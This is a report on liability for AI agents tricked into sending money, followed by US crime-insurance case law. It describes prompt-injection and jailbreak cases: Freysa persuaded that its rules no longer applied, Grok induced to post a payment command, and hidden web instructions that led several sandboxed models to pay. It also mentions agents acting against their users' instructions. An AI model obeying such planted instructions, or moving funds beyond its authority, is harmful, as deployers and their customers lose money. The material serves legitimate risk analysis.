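# Who pays when an AI agent is tricked into sending money

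## How an AI agent comes to pay a fraudster, and who might bear the loss

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks without a person approving each step. Some agents now spend money, for example by paying a firm's invoices, ordering its stock or buying shoes for a shopper. A fraudster can try to deceive the agent instead of its deployer, the person or firm that puts it to work and gives it access to an account. If the fraud succeeds, the loss may fall on the deployer, an insurer, one of the banks that handled the payment, or perhaps the company that supplied the agent. Insurance policies, banking law and card-network rules all affect who pays, but the people who wrote them mostly had a deceived human in mind.

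AI agents that make payments are still a small part of commerce. John Lewis, the British department store, says 2.5% of searches come from AI agents, up from 0.3% a year earlier, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary by Arzu Abbasova for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London security think tank. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026, it let its agents pay merchants but required a person to approve every purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, expects that safeguard to be dropped, because an agent that must ask each time does little more than speed up checkout.

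In company finance, PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) ranks an agent's authority to create vendors, approve invoices and release payments as a greater danger than hallucination, in which a model confidently invents facts. Firms have long split those powers among employees so that one deceived clerk cannot move money alone, and they lose that safeguard when a single agent holds all of them.

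### From instruction to settlement

Suppose a firm connects an agent to a mailbox, accounting software and a bank account so that the agent can pay the firm's bills. The firm gives it a standing instruction to pay invoices from known suppliers as they fall due, but to ask first above some amount. When an invoice arrives, the model picks out the payee, account number, sum and date, and may compare them with a purchase order. It then produces a structured request, which ordinary software turns into a payment order and sends to the firm's payment service provider, meaning the bank or other regulated firm that holds the account or carries out the payment. The provider checks the order's credentials and the account balance, and may run its own fraud screening. The provider then sends the money to the payee's bank, although nobody at the firm has looked at the invoice.

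This kind of transfer is a push payment, meaning that the payer's side sends the money from its own account. With a card charge or a direct debit, the payee collects it. Card networks have a long-standing procedure for reversing a charge, but a push payment usually comes back only if the receiving bank still holds the money or a rule requires a bank to refund it. Cryptocurrency is even harder to recover. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, recovery after a wallet has signed and broadcast a transfer depends on counterparties, public pressure or the police.

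Prompt injection can deceive an agent through the material it reads, such as an invoice or web page. An attacker places text there that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. This works because a language model receives its deployer's instructions and the material it is working on as one run of text, and has no reliable way to separate what it should obey from what it should only read. A person may never see the planted text. On web pages that the security company Zscaler found in 2026, attackers had hidden it off-screen or in metadata, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

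A fraudster doesn't have to hide anything, though. Emails that claim to come from a supplier and give new bank details have fooled human bookkeepers for years, and an agent may also accept one because it looks right. The agent is then following its real instructions but relying on false information. This is hard to distinguish from prompt injection in practice, because a notice of new bank details is both a claim and a request, but the distinction could matter where an insurance clause depends on someone having impersonated a supplier.

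A thief with stolen credentials does not need to trick the agent. If he has the account password, or the key the agent uses to identify itself to the bank, he can send the payment order himself.

### Deception, account takeover and plain error

Payment rules distinguish between account takeovers and cases where a fraudster deceives the payer, even if the bank statements would look identical. In an account takeover, someone else gives the order without the payer's consent, so the payment is legally unauthorised and the payer's bank must usually refund it. When a fraudster deceives the payer into sending the money, the payer gives the order. This is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud, and the UK has a compulsory reimbursement scheme for it. RUSI argues that a deceived agent falls between the two, because the deployer authorised the agent but did not clearly authorise the payment.

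Insurance and reimbursement schemes that depend on a fraud don't apply when an agent loses money through its own error. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, imagines a user who asks an agent to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars. The agent misreads the parameters, places a leveraged bet and loses the money. According to Lichtenberg, nobody currently has to pay it back.

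A real case from February 2026 involved a larger sum. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the owner of an agent named Lobstar Wilde, writing as pashpashpash, describes giving it a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. The agent began sending a few hundred dollars' worth of a token to people who begged from it online. Then a software crash wiped its working memory, including the fact that the wallet already held about 52 million of these tokens, a gift from a stranger. The agent bought about $300 worth for one beggar, checked the balance afterwards, mistook the whole balance for the purchase and sent everything. The owner valued the tokens at roughly $450,000. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, gives a figure of $441,000.

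The owner says no exploit or prompt injection was involved. But the beggar had told a story about a sick uncle, which the owner thought was invented, so arguably about $300 of the loss came from deception and the rest from error. The owner bore the loss, although the tokens had cost him nothing. The publicity also brought in enough trading fees that the wallet, which had started with $50,000, held over $300,000 by the end of the day.

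News reports do not always distinguish these categories. Bonk (2026), in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, cites sources at several banks who say that agents have been acting independently of their users' instructions. That could describe an error, a deception or a takeover, and a bank would owe the customer something different in each case.

### Incidents so far

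The documented cases in which someone induced an agent to release money are nearly all in cryptocurrency, and some of them were staged.

Freysa, a game from late 2024, is the best-known early example. Its makers gave an agent a pot of cryptocurrency, programmed it never to transfer the funds, and charged the public escalating fees to try to persuade it to break that rule. After 482 attempts a player succeeded, chiefly by convincing the agent that its earlier rules no longer applied and that its transfer function was for receiving money. PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI’s Achilles’ Heel, Experts Say* reports that the prize was 13.19 ETH (Ethereum's currency), worth about $47,000. Nobody was defrauded, since the players had paid to try and the pot was there to win. Seth Geftic of the security company Huntress thought the episode taught nothing new, because AI systems used in real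 finance have safeguards that would have stopped it.

The most serious case on record involved Bankr, a service that creates a cryptocurrency wallet for any account on the social network X that interacts with it. Its bot carries out transfers that users request in plain language. One of these wallets was linked to the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. In May 2026 an attacker gave the wallet a membership token that widened its power to transfer funds, then posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it. Grok's public reply contained a payment command addressed to Bankr's bot, which sent three billion units of a token called DRB to the attacker. An earlier version of the bot had ignored everything Grok wrote, to prevent Grok's replies from triggering transfers, but CryptoSlate reports that the rewritten software lacked this block.

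The tokens were worth about $200,000 according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, about $174,000 according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, and between $150,000 and $200,000 according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). About 80% came back, and Bankr's founder left the other 20% to be discussed with the token's holders. A group of those holders called the affair theft and said the attacker had offered to return the 80% only after they obtained his personal details.

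It is hard to say who the payer was. Bankr said that it held no keys to the wallet, that nobody at xAI administered the wallet, and that control of it was tied to Grok's X account. An insurer or a bank would first want to know whose money was lost.

Criminals have also begun to set traps for agents on the open web. One site Zscaler found posed as the documentation for a programming library and told any visiting agent to buy a $3 licence key, payable in cryptocurrency, to fix an error. A sum that small would fall below most approval thresholds. The site was real, but the payments SC Media describes were made in Zscaler's own sandbox, where four of 26 models paid. Forcepoint, another security company, found ten further sets of hidden instructions in live use, with aims that included financial fraud and data destruction, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild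 Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani pointed out that the harm grows with the agent's privileges, and that an agent that can only summarise pages poses little risk.

In the closest documented case involving ordinary shoppers, an AI chatbot recommended fraudulent shops but did not make the payments itself. Russell & Bromley, a British shoe brand, went into administration in January 2026. The retailer Next bought it, its standalone website disappeared, and fraudsters put up copies of the site for customers still looking for it. RUSI reports that in June 2026 Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams for the public, found some of these fakes among ChatGPT's answers to shopping questions. National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, an official UK warning issued with Ask Silver, describes cloned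 shops that receive hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations and take payment for goods that never arrive.

According to the warning, criminals "poisoned" the models by planting material in their training data. But there may be a simpler explanation. As TechSpot noted, with no official site left, shoppers are more likely to rely on whatever source comes up first. A chatbot that searches the web is in much the same position.

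Chatbots kept recommending scam shops after the problem was publicised. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports a test by the company Podqi covering about 151 brands, in which risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. "Risky" included sellers of knock-offs as well as impostors, so not every case was like that of Russell & Bromley. Only 9% of the answers that showed a risky site warned the shopper away from it. The shopper still had to type in a card number, and an agent with a stored card would remove that last chance to notice the scam.

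None of these incidents involves a business's agent paying a false invoice by bank transfer. Such losses may still be rare, or firms may keep quiet about them, whereas a public ledger makes a cryptocurrency theft hard to hide. Either way, this report has to apply the rules for bank payments, cards and crime insurance to hypothetical cases.

### Three cases

The small-business case is adapted from a RUSI hypothetical in which a microbusiness uses an agent to pay routine invoices below £1,000. In this version, a UK business receives a £900 invoice by email, with hidden text that gives the fraudster's bank details. The agent sends the money there by bank transfer. The owner has not clicked a malicious link or approved the payment.

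In the company case, a US company's agent sends $250,000 to a fraudster posing as a supplier. The company has a crime policy, which is commercial insurance for a firm's own losses from theft, forgery and fraud. The policy's overall limit is $1,000,000, but it has a lower limit, or sublimit, of $100,000 for social engineering, the insurers' term for losses where a false instruction or an impersonation deceives someone into sending money. The company bears the first $25,000 of a claim as a deductible. Because the $250,000 loss is well within the overall limit but far above the sublimit, recovering most of the money depends on which clause applies.

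In the shopper case, a consumer asks an agent to buy something from a well-known shop. The agent lands on a copy of the shop's website and pays $300 by card, and nothing arrives.

### Who might pay

| Party | How the loss could reach it | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | It keeps the loss unless a rule or a contract moves it elsewhere | All three |
| Crime insurer | It pays if a clause in the policy covers the loss and no exclusion takes the cover away | Company |
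| Payer's bank | It refunds an unauthorised payment, or reimburses a deceived customer where a scheme requires it | Small business, company |
| Fraudster's bank | It contributes to reimbursement under a scheme, or loses a lawsuit over the account it ran for the fraudster | Small business, company |
| Card issuer | It refunds the cardholder and tries to recover the money from the merchant's side | Shopper |
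| Merchant | The card network reverses the charge against it, though here the merchant is the fraudster and may have vanished | Shopper |
| Agent supplier | It pays damages to the deployer, or to an insurer that has already paid the deployer and taken over the claim | All three |

Some of these parties are already taking positions. RUSI reports that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned in October 2026 about "rogue agents" and urged customers to understand the risk of a "liability transfer". Wagman lists similar parties for cases where an agent stays within its budget but goes against its user's wishes, and finds no rule that decides among them. More rules cover fraud, but they depend on facts about a human payer, and it is often unclear what the equivalent facts are when software made the payment.

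The difficult question for APP reimbursement and social engineering cover is whether the fraudster deceived a person. The owner in the small-business case believed nothing false about the invoice, because she never saw it. A bank's duty to refund an unauthorised payment depends instead on whether the payer consented to that particular payment or only to having an agent that pays bills. RUSI distinguishes between authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details and wider discretion to choose recipients. A deployer could set up the same agent either way without much thought. Consent also matters in card disputes, as does the simpler question of whether the goods arrived.

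Insurers also often ask whether the insured carried out a required check before the money was sent. The usual check is call-back verification, which means confirming a new or changed payment instruction through a contact detail already on file. In the company case, the claim could fail because nobody called the number the company already had for the supplier.

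## Computer fraud and funds transfer fraud cover in crime policies

Whether anyone called the supplier matters mostly for social engineering cover, which in the company case pays at most $100,000. The company would recover more if its computer fraud or funds transfer fraud cover applied. Insurers wrote both for cases where an outsider breaks into a computer system or sends a bank false orders. US courts have disagreed about how broadly to read the wording when the fraudster gets the victim to send the money.

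### How a crime policy is put together

A crime policy covers only the losses described in its insuring agreements. Each agreement is a clause covering one kind of loss, such as theft by an employee, a forged cheque or the robbery of a safe. A schedule gives each agreement its own limit and deductible, and an agreement with no limit listed provides no cover. Allmerica Financial Benefits Insurance Company's *Government Crime Policy Declarations* for the town of Canton, Connecticut, covering 2021 to 2024, set limits of $500,000 for employee theft, $100,000 for computer and funds transfer fraud, and $15,000 for "false pretenses", its name for social engineering.

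Canton's insurer used a standard form from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts wording that US insurers adopt or amend. Under that form, an insured whose loss falls under several agreements can't combine their limits and can collect at most the largest one. PropertyCasualty360's *Commercial Crime Coverage Form* (2015), a commentary on the version for businesses, explains that the deductible is subtracted from the whole loss before the limit applies. If the company's policy works the same way, and its computer fraud cover carries the full $1,000,000 limit, a successful computer fraud claim would pay $225,000 of the $250,000 loss. The social engineering cover would pay $100,000, which is $125,000 less.

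ISO's 2015 form covers computer fraud and funds transfer fraud in two halves of one agreement. The computer fraud half covers loss "resulting directly from a fraudulent" entry of electronic data or a computer program into a system that the insured owns, leases or operates. It also covers a fraudulent change to data or programs already there. The entry or change must cause money to leave. The funds transfer half covers loss from a fraudulent instruction that directs a bank to pay money out of the insured's account.

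Many policies have a different computer fraud clause, which covers money lost as a direct result of "the use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer". This "use" wording looks broader than ISO's "entry" wording, because it doesn't require the fraudster to put anything into the insured's system. Both contain the word "directly". In *Clever Criminals and the Evolving ISO Crime Fidelity Program*, ISO's parent company, Verisk, announced revised forms for many states from June 2022, so a policy sold today may have different wording.

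### What counts as a fraudulent entry

The leading decision on "entry" is *Universal Am. Corp. v Nat'l Union Fire Ins. Co. of Pittsburgh, PA* (2015), from the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. A health insurer had let medical providers submit claims directly into its billing system, which approved and paid the great majority without manual review. The insurer paid more than $18 million for treatment that never took place.

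Universal argued that entering a false claim is a fraudulent entry. The court read "fraudulent" as describing the act of entering, not the data, so the cover applied to unauthorised access, such as hacking, but not to false content entered by authorised users. The lack of human review did not change the result.

Medidata, which provides cloud services for clinical trials, later won under similar wording and the same state's law. According to the Southern District of New York's *Medidata Solutions, Inc. v. Federal Insurance Co.* (2017), an accounts payable employee received an email in September 2014 that appeared to come from the company's president. It told her to help a lawyer with a confidential acquisition. The supposed lawyer phoned her to demand a transfer, and a second fake email asked two senior colleagues to approve it. They did, and $4,770,226 went to the fraudster. The scheme ended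 two days later, when one of the approvers noticed a strange reply address on another request.

The fraudster's emails contained code that made Gmail match them to the president's profile and display his name and photograph. Federal Insurance argued that Medidata's inbox was open to messages from anyone, so the entry of these emails was authorised. The trial judge disagreed, and the Second Circuit upheld an award of about $5.8 million including interest in *Medidata Solutions Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company* (2018). The appeals judges treated the spoofing code as a fraudulent entry of data, and its effect on the displayed sender as a fraudulent change. They distinguished the Universal case, in which the computers had only processed false claims, because they considered that this attack had compromised the email system itself.

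The distinction between using a computer to deceive someone and interfering with how the computer works is a fine one, since the emails to Medidata did both.

### Whether the loss followed directly

US federal appeals courts have reached conflicting results on whether a deceived employee's decision to pay breaks the link between the fraud and the loss. Each court covers a region of the country and applies state law to most insurance disputes.

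The insured lost its case in the Fifth Circuit's *Apache Corporation v. Great American Insurance Company* (2016). In March 2013 someone claiming to represent Petrofac, a supplier, phoned an employee at the oil company Apache and asked to change the supplier's bank details. The employee asked for the request on letterhead. It arrived by email a week later from a lookalike domain, and another employee checked it by calling the number on the fake letterhead. Apache then paid about $7 million of genuine Petrofac invoices into the fraudsters' account. It recovered much of the money but claimed a remaining loss of about $2.4 million, before a $1 million deductible.

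Apache's policy had the "use" wording, and a trial judge ruled for Apache. The Fifth Circuit reversed, calling the email "merely incidental" to a transfer that Apache had authorised. It pointed to the phone calls, the botched check and the supervisor's approval, and held that Apache had paid because it owed money on real invoices. The judges also worried that almost every fraud now involves an email, so a broader reading would turn computer fraud cover into insurance against fraud in general.

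In *American Tooling Center, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America* (2018), the Sixth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on similar facts. An impostor posing as a Chinese supplier emailed new bank details to a Michigan manufacturer, which had no process for verifying them. The treasurer entered them on the bank's website, a colleague approved each payment, and the company lost about $834,000. Travelers argued that computer fraud meant something like hacking. The court rejected that argument because Travelers could have written that limit into its definition but had not.

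Travelers also argued that the company had suffered no direct loss, because it already owed the supplier the money. The court disagreed, reasoning that a debtor whose five-dollar bill is snatched by a thief just before he repays a debt has still lost five dollars. It also found that the employees' decisions did not break the chain of causation, because the fraudulent emails had induced all of them. The Second Circuit reasoned similarly about Medidata's staff, who believed they were acting for the president.

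The fraud against Apache began with a phone call, which may explain a little of the difference, but most of it comes from the judges' disagreement about whether a victim's own mistaken decision is part of the fraud or a separate cause. The Sixth Circuit's opinion is a published precedent, while those in Apache and Medidata are non-precedential, so the insureds' side has somewhat more formal weight.

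### Interactive Communications: a machine exploited, and no one deceived into approving a payment

The appeals ruling that most closely resembles an AI agent case concerned a telephone system. Interactive Communications (InComm) sold prepaid vouchers called chits in shops such as CVS and Walgreens. A buyer phoned InComm and entered a debit card number and the PIN on the chit, and the chit's value became available on the card at once. Eight computers handled the calls.

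Between November 2013 and May 2014, fraudsters exploited a glitch by making simultaneous calls about the same chit. One call loaded the chit's value onto a card, while the other reset the chit to unredeemed so they could use it again. They made 25,553 fraudulent redemptions with 1,988 chits, about 13 per chit. InComm lost $11.4 million and sued over the $10.7 million that had gone to cards issued by one bank, Bancorp.

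InComm's policy had the "use" wording. The trial judge thought the fraudsters had used telephones, not computers, and noted there was no evidence the callers knew a computer was answering. The Eleventh Circuit rejected this view in *Interactive Communications International, Inc., et al v. Great American Insurance Company* (2018), reasoning that the callers had used InComm's computers to get what they wanted and that the policy did not require them to know it. This part of the ruling helps a company whose AI agent was deceived, because it means an outsider can "use" the victim's own computer by feeding it inputs it accepts, without breaking in.

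InComm still lost, because the court defined "directly" as "straightaway, immediately, and without any intervention or interruption". It divided the fraud into four steps:

1. The fraudsters redeemed a chit twice, which gave a card extra spending power but moved none of InComm's money.
2. InComm sent matching funds to an account at Bancorp, usually within 24 hours.
3. The cardholder bought something.
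4. Bancorp paid the merchant from that account.

InComm argued that its loss occurred at step 2, when it sent the funds. The court held that it occurred at step 4, because InComm kept some control of the money until then. InComm had once spotted $1.9 million of duplicate redemptions and blocked the cards without telling Bancorp for nearly a month. That money was still in the account when the court ruled. After a false redemption, InComm, the cardholder and Bancorp all had to act before a merchant was paid, which could take days, months or even years.

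The decision depends partly on how InComm argued its case. A fraudster could have spent the money almost immediately, even before InComm sent anything to Bancorp, which would have shortened the chain of events. The court noted this in a footnote but did not pursue it because InComm had always argued that its loss occurred at step 2.

So InComm lost because it still had some control over the money for a while after transferring it, not because a machine had made the mistake. The Sixth Circuit read the decision the same way two months later. It thought the Eleventh Circuit would have found a direct loss if the money had passed the "point of no return" when InComm transferred it.

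### The two tests in the company case

None of these rulings involved an AI agent. Specialist guidance from 2026 still focuses on deceived staff. *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* (DeField, Weeks and Moore, 2026) and *Money in Motion* (PLUS, 2026), an insurance association's summary of a panel on wire fraud, both discuss AI as something that makes fraudsters more convincing. A lawyer in a dispute over a deceived agent therefore has to argue from the older cases.

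Directness is probably the easier test for the company to meet. The agent reads the fraudster's message and sends a payment order, and the bank transfers $250,000, perhaps within minutes. There is no supervisor's approval or botched phone call of the kind that counted against Apache. Unlike InComm's money, the $250,000 does not sit in an account that the company can freeze.

An insurer would still have an argument against cover if the agent paid a real debt into the wrong account, because the Fifth Circuit's point about genuine invoices applies as much to software as to a clerk. That argument is weaker if the invoice was also fake.

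Delay could also weaken the company's computer fraud claim. Suppose the fraudster's message led the agent to replace the supplier's stored bank details, and a scheduled payment run sent the money three weeks later. The insurer could argue, as in InComm's case, that the loss came well after the fraud and that the company had time to prevent it. Human approval of payments is a sensible safeguard, but if it failed to catch the fraud, it could also weaken the claim in a court that follows the Fifth Circuit, because it adds another decision between the message and the payment.

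The entry test depends more on how the fraudster deceived the agent. If the invoice contained hidden text, the company can argue that the text was an instruction to its software and not just a false statement. ISO defines a computer program as "a set of related electronic instructions" that direct a computer's operation, and hidden text that makes an agent replace one account number with another arguably fits that definition. Even if a court treated the text as data, it resembles the code in the Medidata emails, which was also invisible to the recipients and changed what the system did. The company's causal argument is stronger than Medidata's because the text caused the transfer with no human step in between.

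The insurer would reply that the agent was an authorised user doing its job. The company connected it to a mailbox to read whatever arrived and gave it credentials to create payments. The agent itself entered the fraudster's account number in the payment order. On this view, nobody gained access to anything, and the hidden text was false content in an invoice, much like the false claims that Universal's system paid automatically. Some policies strengthen this argument by excluding entries by anyone with authorised access.

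Some of the people who defrauded Universal had obtained identifiers for fictitious providers or taken those of real ones, as the Southern District of New York noted, but New York's highest court still treated the claims as coming from authorised users. This weakens an argument the company might make, that Universal's fraudsters were authorised to submit claims whereas an impostor has no authority to send a supplier's invoices.

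The company has a reasonable but uncertain claim under the "entry" wording if the fraudster used hidden text. Its claim would be much weaker if the fraudster simply emailed new bank details and the agent acted on them. The software would then have worked as intended on false information, which is very close to what happened to Universal. This difference matters less under the "use" wording, because the Sixth Circuit accepted ordinary fraudulent emails as computer fraud.

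Cover may also depend on whose computer the fraudster entered. ISO's form requires entry into a system that the insured owns, leases or operates, but an agent may run on its supplier's servers. Medidata's email ran on Google's servers, but its policy extended to systems that the company "utilized", and the parties did not dispute the point on appeal. A company with ISO's wording would have to argue that it operates the agent even though someone else runs the hardware.

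Insurers can narrow the clause further. Allmerica Financial Benefits Insurance Company replaced the computer fraud half of Canton's cover with cover for unauthorised transfers by "a natural person", other than an employee, who had gained unauthorised access to the town's system. It also limited "computer system" to equipment running software under the town's direct operational control. That clause would almost certainly not cover a payment by a deceived AI agent, because software made the transfer and the fraudster never had access to the system.

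The absence of a human doesn't have to count against the insured. Tokio Marine HCC's *Computer Crime Policy* covers some transfers made "with no action, authorization or intervention by an Employee". That clause protects an institution against losses from its customers' commercial accounts, so it would not help the company whose AI agent was tricked, but it shows that insurers can cover payments made without an employee's involvement.

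### Why funds transfer fraud cover fits less well

Funds transfer fraud cover is mainly for losses caused by a fraudster who contacts the bank and pretends to be the account holder. ISO's definition requires an electronic instruction that appears to come from the insured but was "fraudulently issued by someone else without your knowledge or consent". If a thief stole the agent's key and ordered the payment himself, the instruction would fit this definition well.

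This cover fits a deceived agent badly because the payment order came from the company's own system, with valid credentials. Insurers already make this argument about employees. *Social Engineering Fraud and Your Crime Policy*, by the law firm Ward and Smith, explains that the impostor usually gives the false instruction to the employee, who then gives the bank a genuine one. Some courts have accepted that the instruction to the bank was not fraudulent, even though the employee was deceived.

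The trial judge in Medidata's case, in the Southern District of New York, rejected this argument. The judge held that the employees' willingness to send the payment did not make it valid, because the fraudster had obtained their consent by trick, and wrote that "larceny by trick is still larceny". The Second Circuit did not decide this question because the computer fraud cover was enough to resolve the appeal.

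If an AI agent made the payment, the company could go further and argue that there was no consent to invalidate, because nobody there knew about the payment to the fraudster. The insurer would answer that the company had consented in advance by authorizing the agent to pay invoices, and had chosen not to know about each transfer.

Even if the company won on consent, ISO's wording would require it to show that "someone else" issued the instruction. The definition in Medidata's policy did not contain those words. The company's best argument is that the fraudster really wrote the payment order, through the hidden text, and the agent only passed it on. That argument is fairly persuasive if the hidden text supplied the payee, account number and amount. It is much weaker if the agent was already going to pay a genuine invoice and took only the account number from the fraudster.

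## Exclusions for voluntary parting and authorised data entry

A company that proves computer fraud can still lose its claim if an exclusion applies. Insurers often rely on two exclusions when a fraudster has deceived an employee. The voluntary-parting exclusion removes cover when the insured was tricked into willingly handing over its property. The data-entry exclusion removes cover for losses caused by data that an authorised person entered into the insured's computers. Both depend on what a person did, so a company whose software paid the fraudster can make arguments against them that would fail if a clerk had paid.

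### From car dealers to wire transfers

Car dealers' theft policies contained voluntary-parting exclusions by the early 1950s. In *Galloway v. Marathon Insurance Company* (1952), a case before the Arkansas Supreme Court, dealers had sold a car to a man who paid with a cheque he knew was worthless. Their policy covered theft but excluded cases where they had voluntarily parted with a car because of a trick, so the insurer owed nothing. Theft insurance is mainly for property taken against the owner's will. Dealers who accept a bad cheque have agreed to the sale, and insurers presumably did not want to cover losses from dealers trusting the wrong customers.

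PropertyCasualty360's *False Pretense Exclusion and Theft Coverage* (2012) discusses two less obvious cases. In one, a supposed customer forces the salesman out of the car during a test drive. In the other, he asks to hear the engine, gets the keys and drives away. The commentary treats both as thefts because the dealer did not voluntarily part with the car. The second is useful for thinking about AI agents because the dealer handed over the keys, but only for a limited purpose.

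Older policies often also excluded losses from dishonesty by people to whom the insured had entrusted its property. The policy in *Outwest Bean, Inc. v. National F. Ins. Co. of Hartford*, a 1973 Colorado appeal, had both exclusions. The insured had released truckloads of beans to a buyer that apparently did not exist, and the court held that the voluntary-parting clause barred the claim.

Insurers needed the voluntary parting exclusion because an exclusion for entrusted property might not apply when a swindler takes the property. In *Freedman v. Queen* (1961), the Supreme Court of California found it at least tenable that nobody "entrusts" goods to a person who obtains them by fraud. It adopted that reading because courts interpret unclear policy wording in the insured's favour. It added that an insurer can exclude losses from tricks if it does so clearly.

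### Deceived employees

Most modern versions of the exclusion also apply when someone acting for the insured hands over the property. ISO's form refers to "anyone else acting on your express or implied authority". US courts have readily applied such wording to employees who wired money to fraudsters.

The D&O Diary's *Voluntary Parting Exclusion Precludes Coverage for Social Engineering Fraud Loss* (2020) describes a federal case in Virginia. In October 2018 an employee of Midlothian Enterprises received an email that appeared to be from the company's president, and wired $42,302 to an account in Alabama. Midlothian argued that she had no authority to make the payment because the president had never asked for it. Judge John Gibney thought this argument led to "absurd results", since an exclusion meant for fraud would then never apply when a fraudster impersonated the boss. The employee had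 authority to make transfers of that kind and made this one freely.

In the South Carolina Court of Appeals case *Speights v. Chubb Limited* (2026), a law firm's bookkeeper received an email from the account of Daniel Speights, a lawyer there, asking her to wire $250,000 (the same sum as in the company case) to Hong Kong. She replied to ask whether the payment was personal. A hacker who controlled the account said yes, and she sent the money from Speights's own bank account.

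The firm's policy excluded voluntary parting "by you or anyone else to whom you have entrusted the property". Speights argued that people do not act voluntarily if they are unaware of what they are doing. The court answered that the transfer was voluntary because the bookkeeper had intended to wire the money, even though the bookkeeper had not intended the outcome.

The Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog criticises the Speights decision, sees it as part of a national trend, and says that insurers wrote these policies before phishing existed. The ruling has no precedential value, although the judges cited several federal trial courts that had reached the same conclusion. The D&O Diary is more cautious about generalising, because results vary with the facts and the policy wording.

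Part of that variation comes from where the exclusion appears. Midlothian and Speights both claimed under endorsements that added theft of money to a policy. The ISO form that Allmerica Financial Benefits Insurance Company used for Canton applies the voluntary-parting exclusion only to the agreements for theft and robbery. Computer and funds transfer fraud has its own exclusions for authorised access and fraudulent instructions. The American Bar Association's *Annotated Commercial Crime Insurance Policy* lists the same three exclusions for the business version. If the company's policy follows ISO's arrangement, the voluntary-parting exclusion does not bar its $225,000 computer fraud claim, though an insurer can write the exclusion more broadly.

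### Instructions sent by email

An insurer can avoid arguments about whether a transfer was voluntary by excluding losses from fraudulent emails. Such an exclusion was at issue in the Seventh Circuit's *Office of the Special Deputy Receiver v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company*, decided in June 2026. The Office is an Illinois nonprofit that manages the affairs of failed insurance companies. Hackers took over its chief financial officer's email account and told other employees to transfer money for new investments. They also changed the account's settings so that they could answer questions about the transfers. The Office sent nearly $7 million over a few weeks and recovered about $3 million, losing nearly $4 million.

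Hartford's computer fraud coverage used the "entry" wording. A separate rider covered fraudulent emails only if they appeared to come from a customer or someone acting for one. The rider excluded every other loss from a transfer made in good faith "in reliance upon a fraudulent instruction sent to" the Office by email.

The Office argued that the hackers' emails had been sent within the organisation rather than to it. The court called this semantics, because the employees who received the emails were part of the Office. The Office also pointed out that the exclusion removed losses that the computer fraud clause would otherwise cover. The court replied that exclusions are supposed to do that, and that the clause still covered computer fraud in which nobody relied on an emailed instruction.

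The same theft initially had a different result under another insurer's policy. The trial court found that unresolved facts prevented a ruling on that policy's computer fraud provision, according to Simpson Thacher's *Illinois Court Addresses Scope Of Coverage For Losses Arising Out Of Cyber-Crime* (2025). The Office later agreed to drop its claims against that insurer, so no court decided whether the provision applied.

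An exclusion like Hartford's would probably apply to a deceived AI agent too, because it concerns transfers by the insured and does not mention employees. The company could argue that it did not rely on the email, since nobody there read it. But the company chose to let software read and act on its email, and a court may well treat the agent's reliance as the company's own. The company would have a better argument if the fraudster hid the text on a web page or in a supplier's online portal, because that is not an instruction sent by email. Text hidden in an emailed invoice probably would count as one.

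### Data entered by a natural person

The Ninth Circuit decided *Aqua Star (USA) Corp. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety* (2018) on the data-entry exclusion. Fraudulent emails led Aqua Star employees to change wiring details on the company's computers and send four payments to a fraudster. Aqua Star's policy excluded loss resulting "directly or indirectly" from "the input of Electronic Data by a natural person" with authority to enter its computer system.

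The court assumed that the computer fraud clause covered the loss, but held that the exclusion plainly applied. Washington law sometimes allows a claim when a covered cause sets off a chain of events that includes an excluded cause. The judges refused to apply that rule because they saw only one cause, the computer fraud.

Three months later, the Sixth Circuit held that the same Travelers exclusion did not apply in American Tooling's case. The policy's definition of "Electronic Data" left out information that provides "instructions or directions to a Computer System". When the treasurer typed the impostor's bank details into the bank's website, he was telling a computer where to send money, so the court found that he had not entered Electronic Data. It acknowledged that this was arguably narrower than the term's ordinary meaning, but Travelers had chosen the definition, and Michigan law required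 courts to read exclusions strictly against the insurer.

The Ninth Circuit did not discuss that part of the definition in its short ruling, which, unlike the Sixth Circuit's, is non-precedential.

### Whether software can part with money voluntarily

If the company's policy has a voluntary-parting exclusion that applies to computer fraud and uses the wording from Speights's policy, the insurer must show that the company, or "anyone else" to whom it had entrusted the money, parted with it voluntarily.

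The company would first deny that the agent can be "anyone", since that word ordinarily means a person. The South Carolina judges relied on what the bookkeeper intended, and there is no settled way to determine what a program intended in that sense. Entrusting also suggests a relationship between people. In *Insurance Co. of North America v. Lile* (Montgomery, 1959), a Kentucky car dealers' policy excluded theft by "any person including any employee, entrusted" by the insured. That wording does not obviously cover a program with access to a bank account.

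An insurer might respond that the company entrusted its money to the agent's supplier, which, unlike the agent, is a legal person. This is more plausible if the supplier holds the bank credentials than if the company runs the software itself. But the supplier usually knows nothing about the individual payment, so it is hard to say that the supplier made it willingly.

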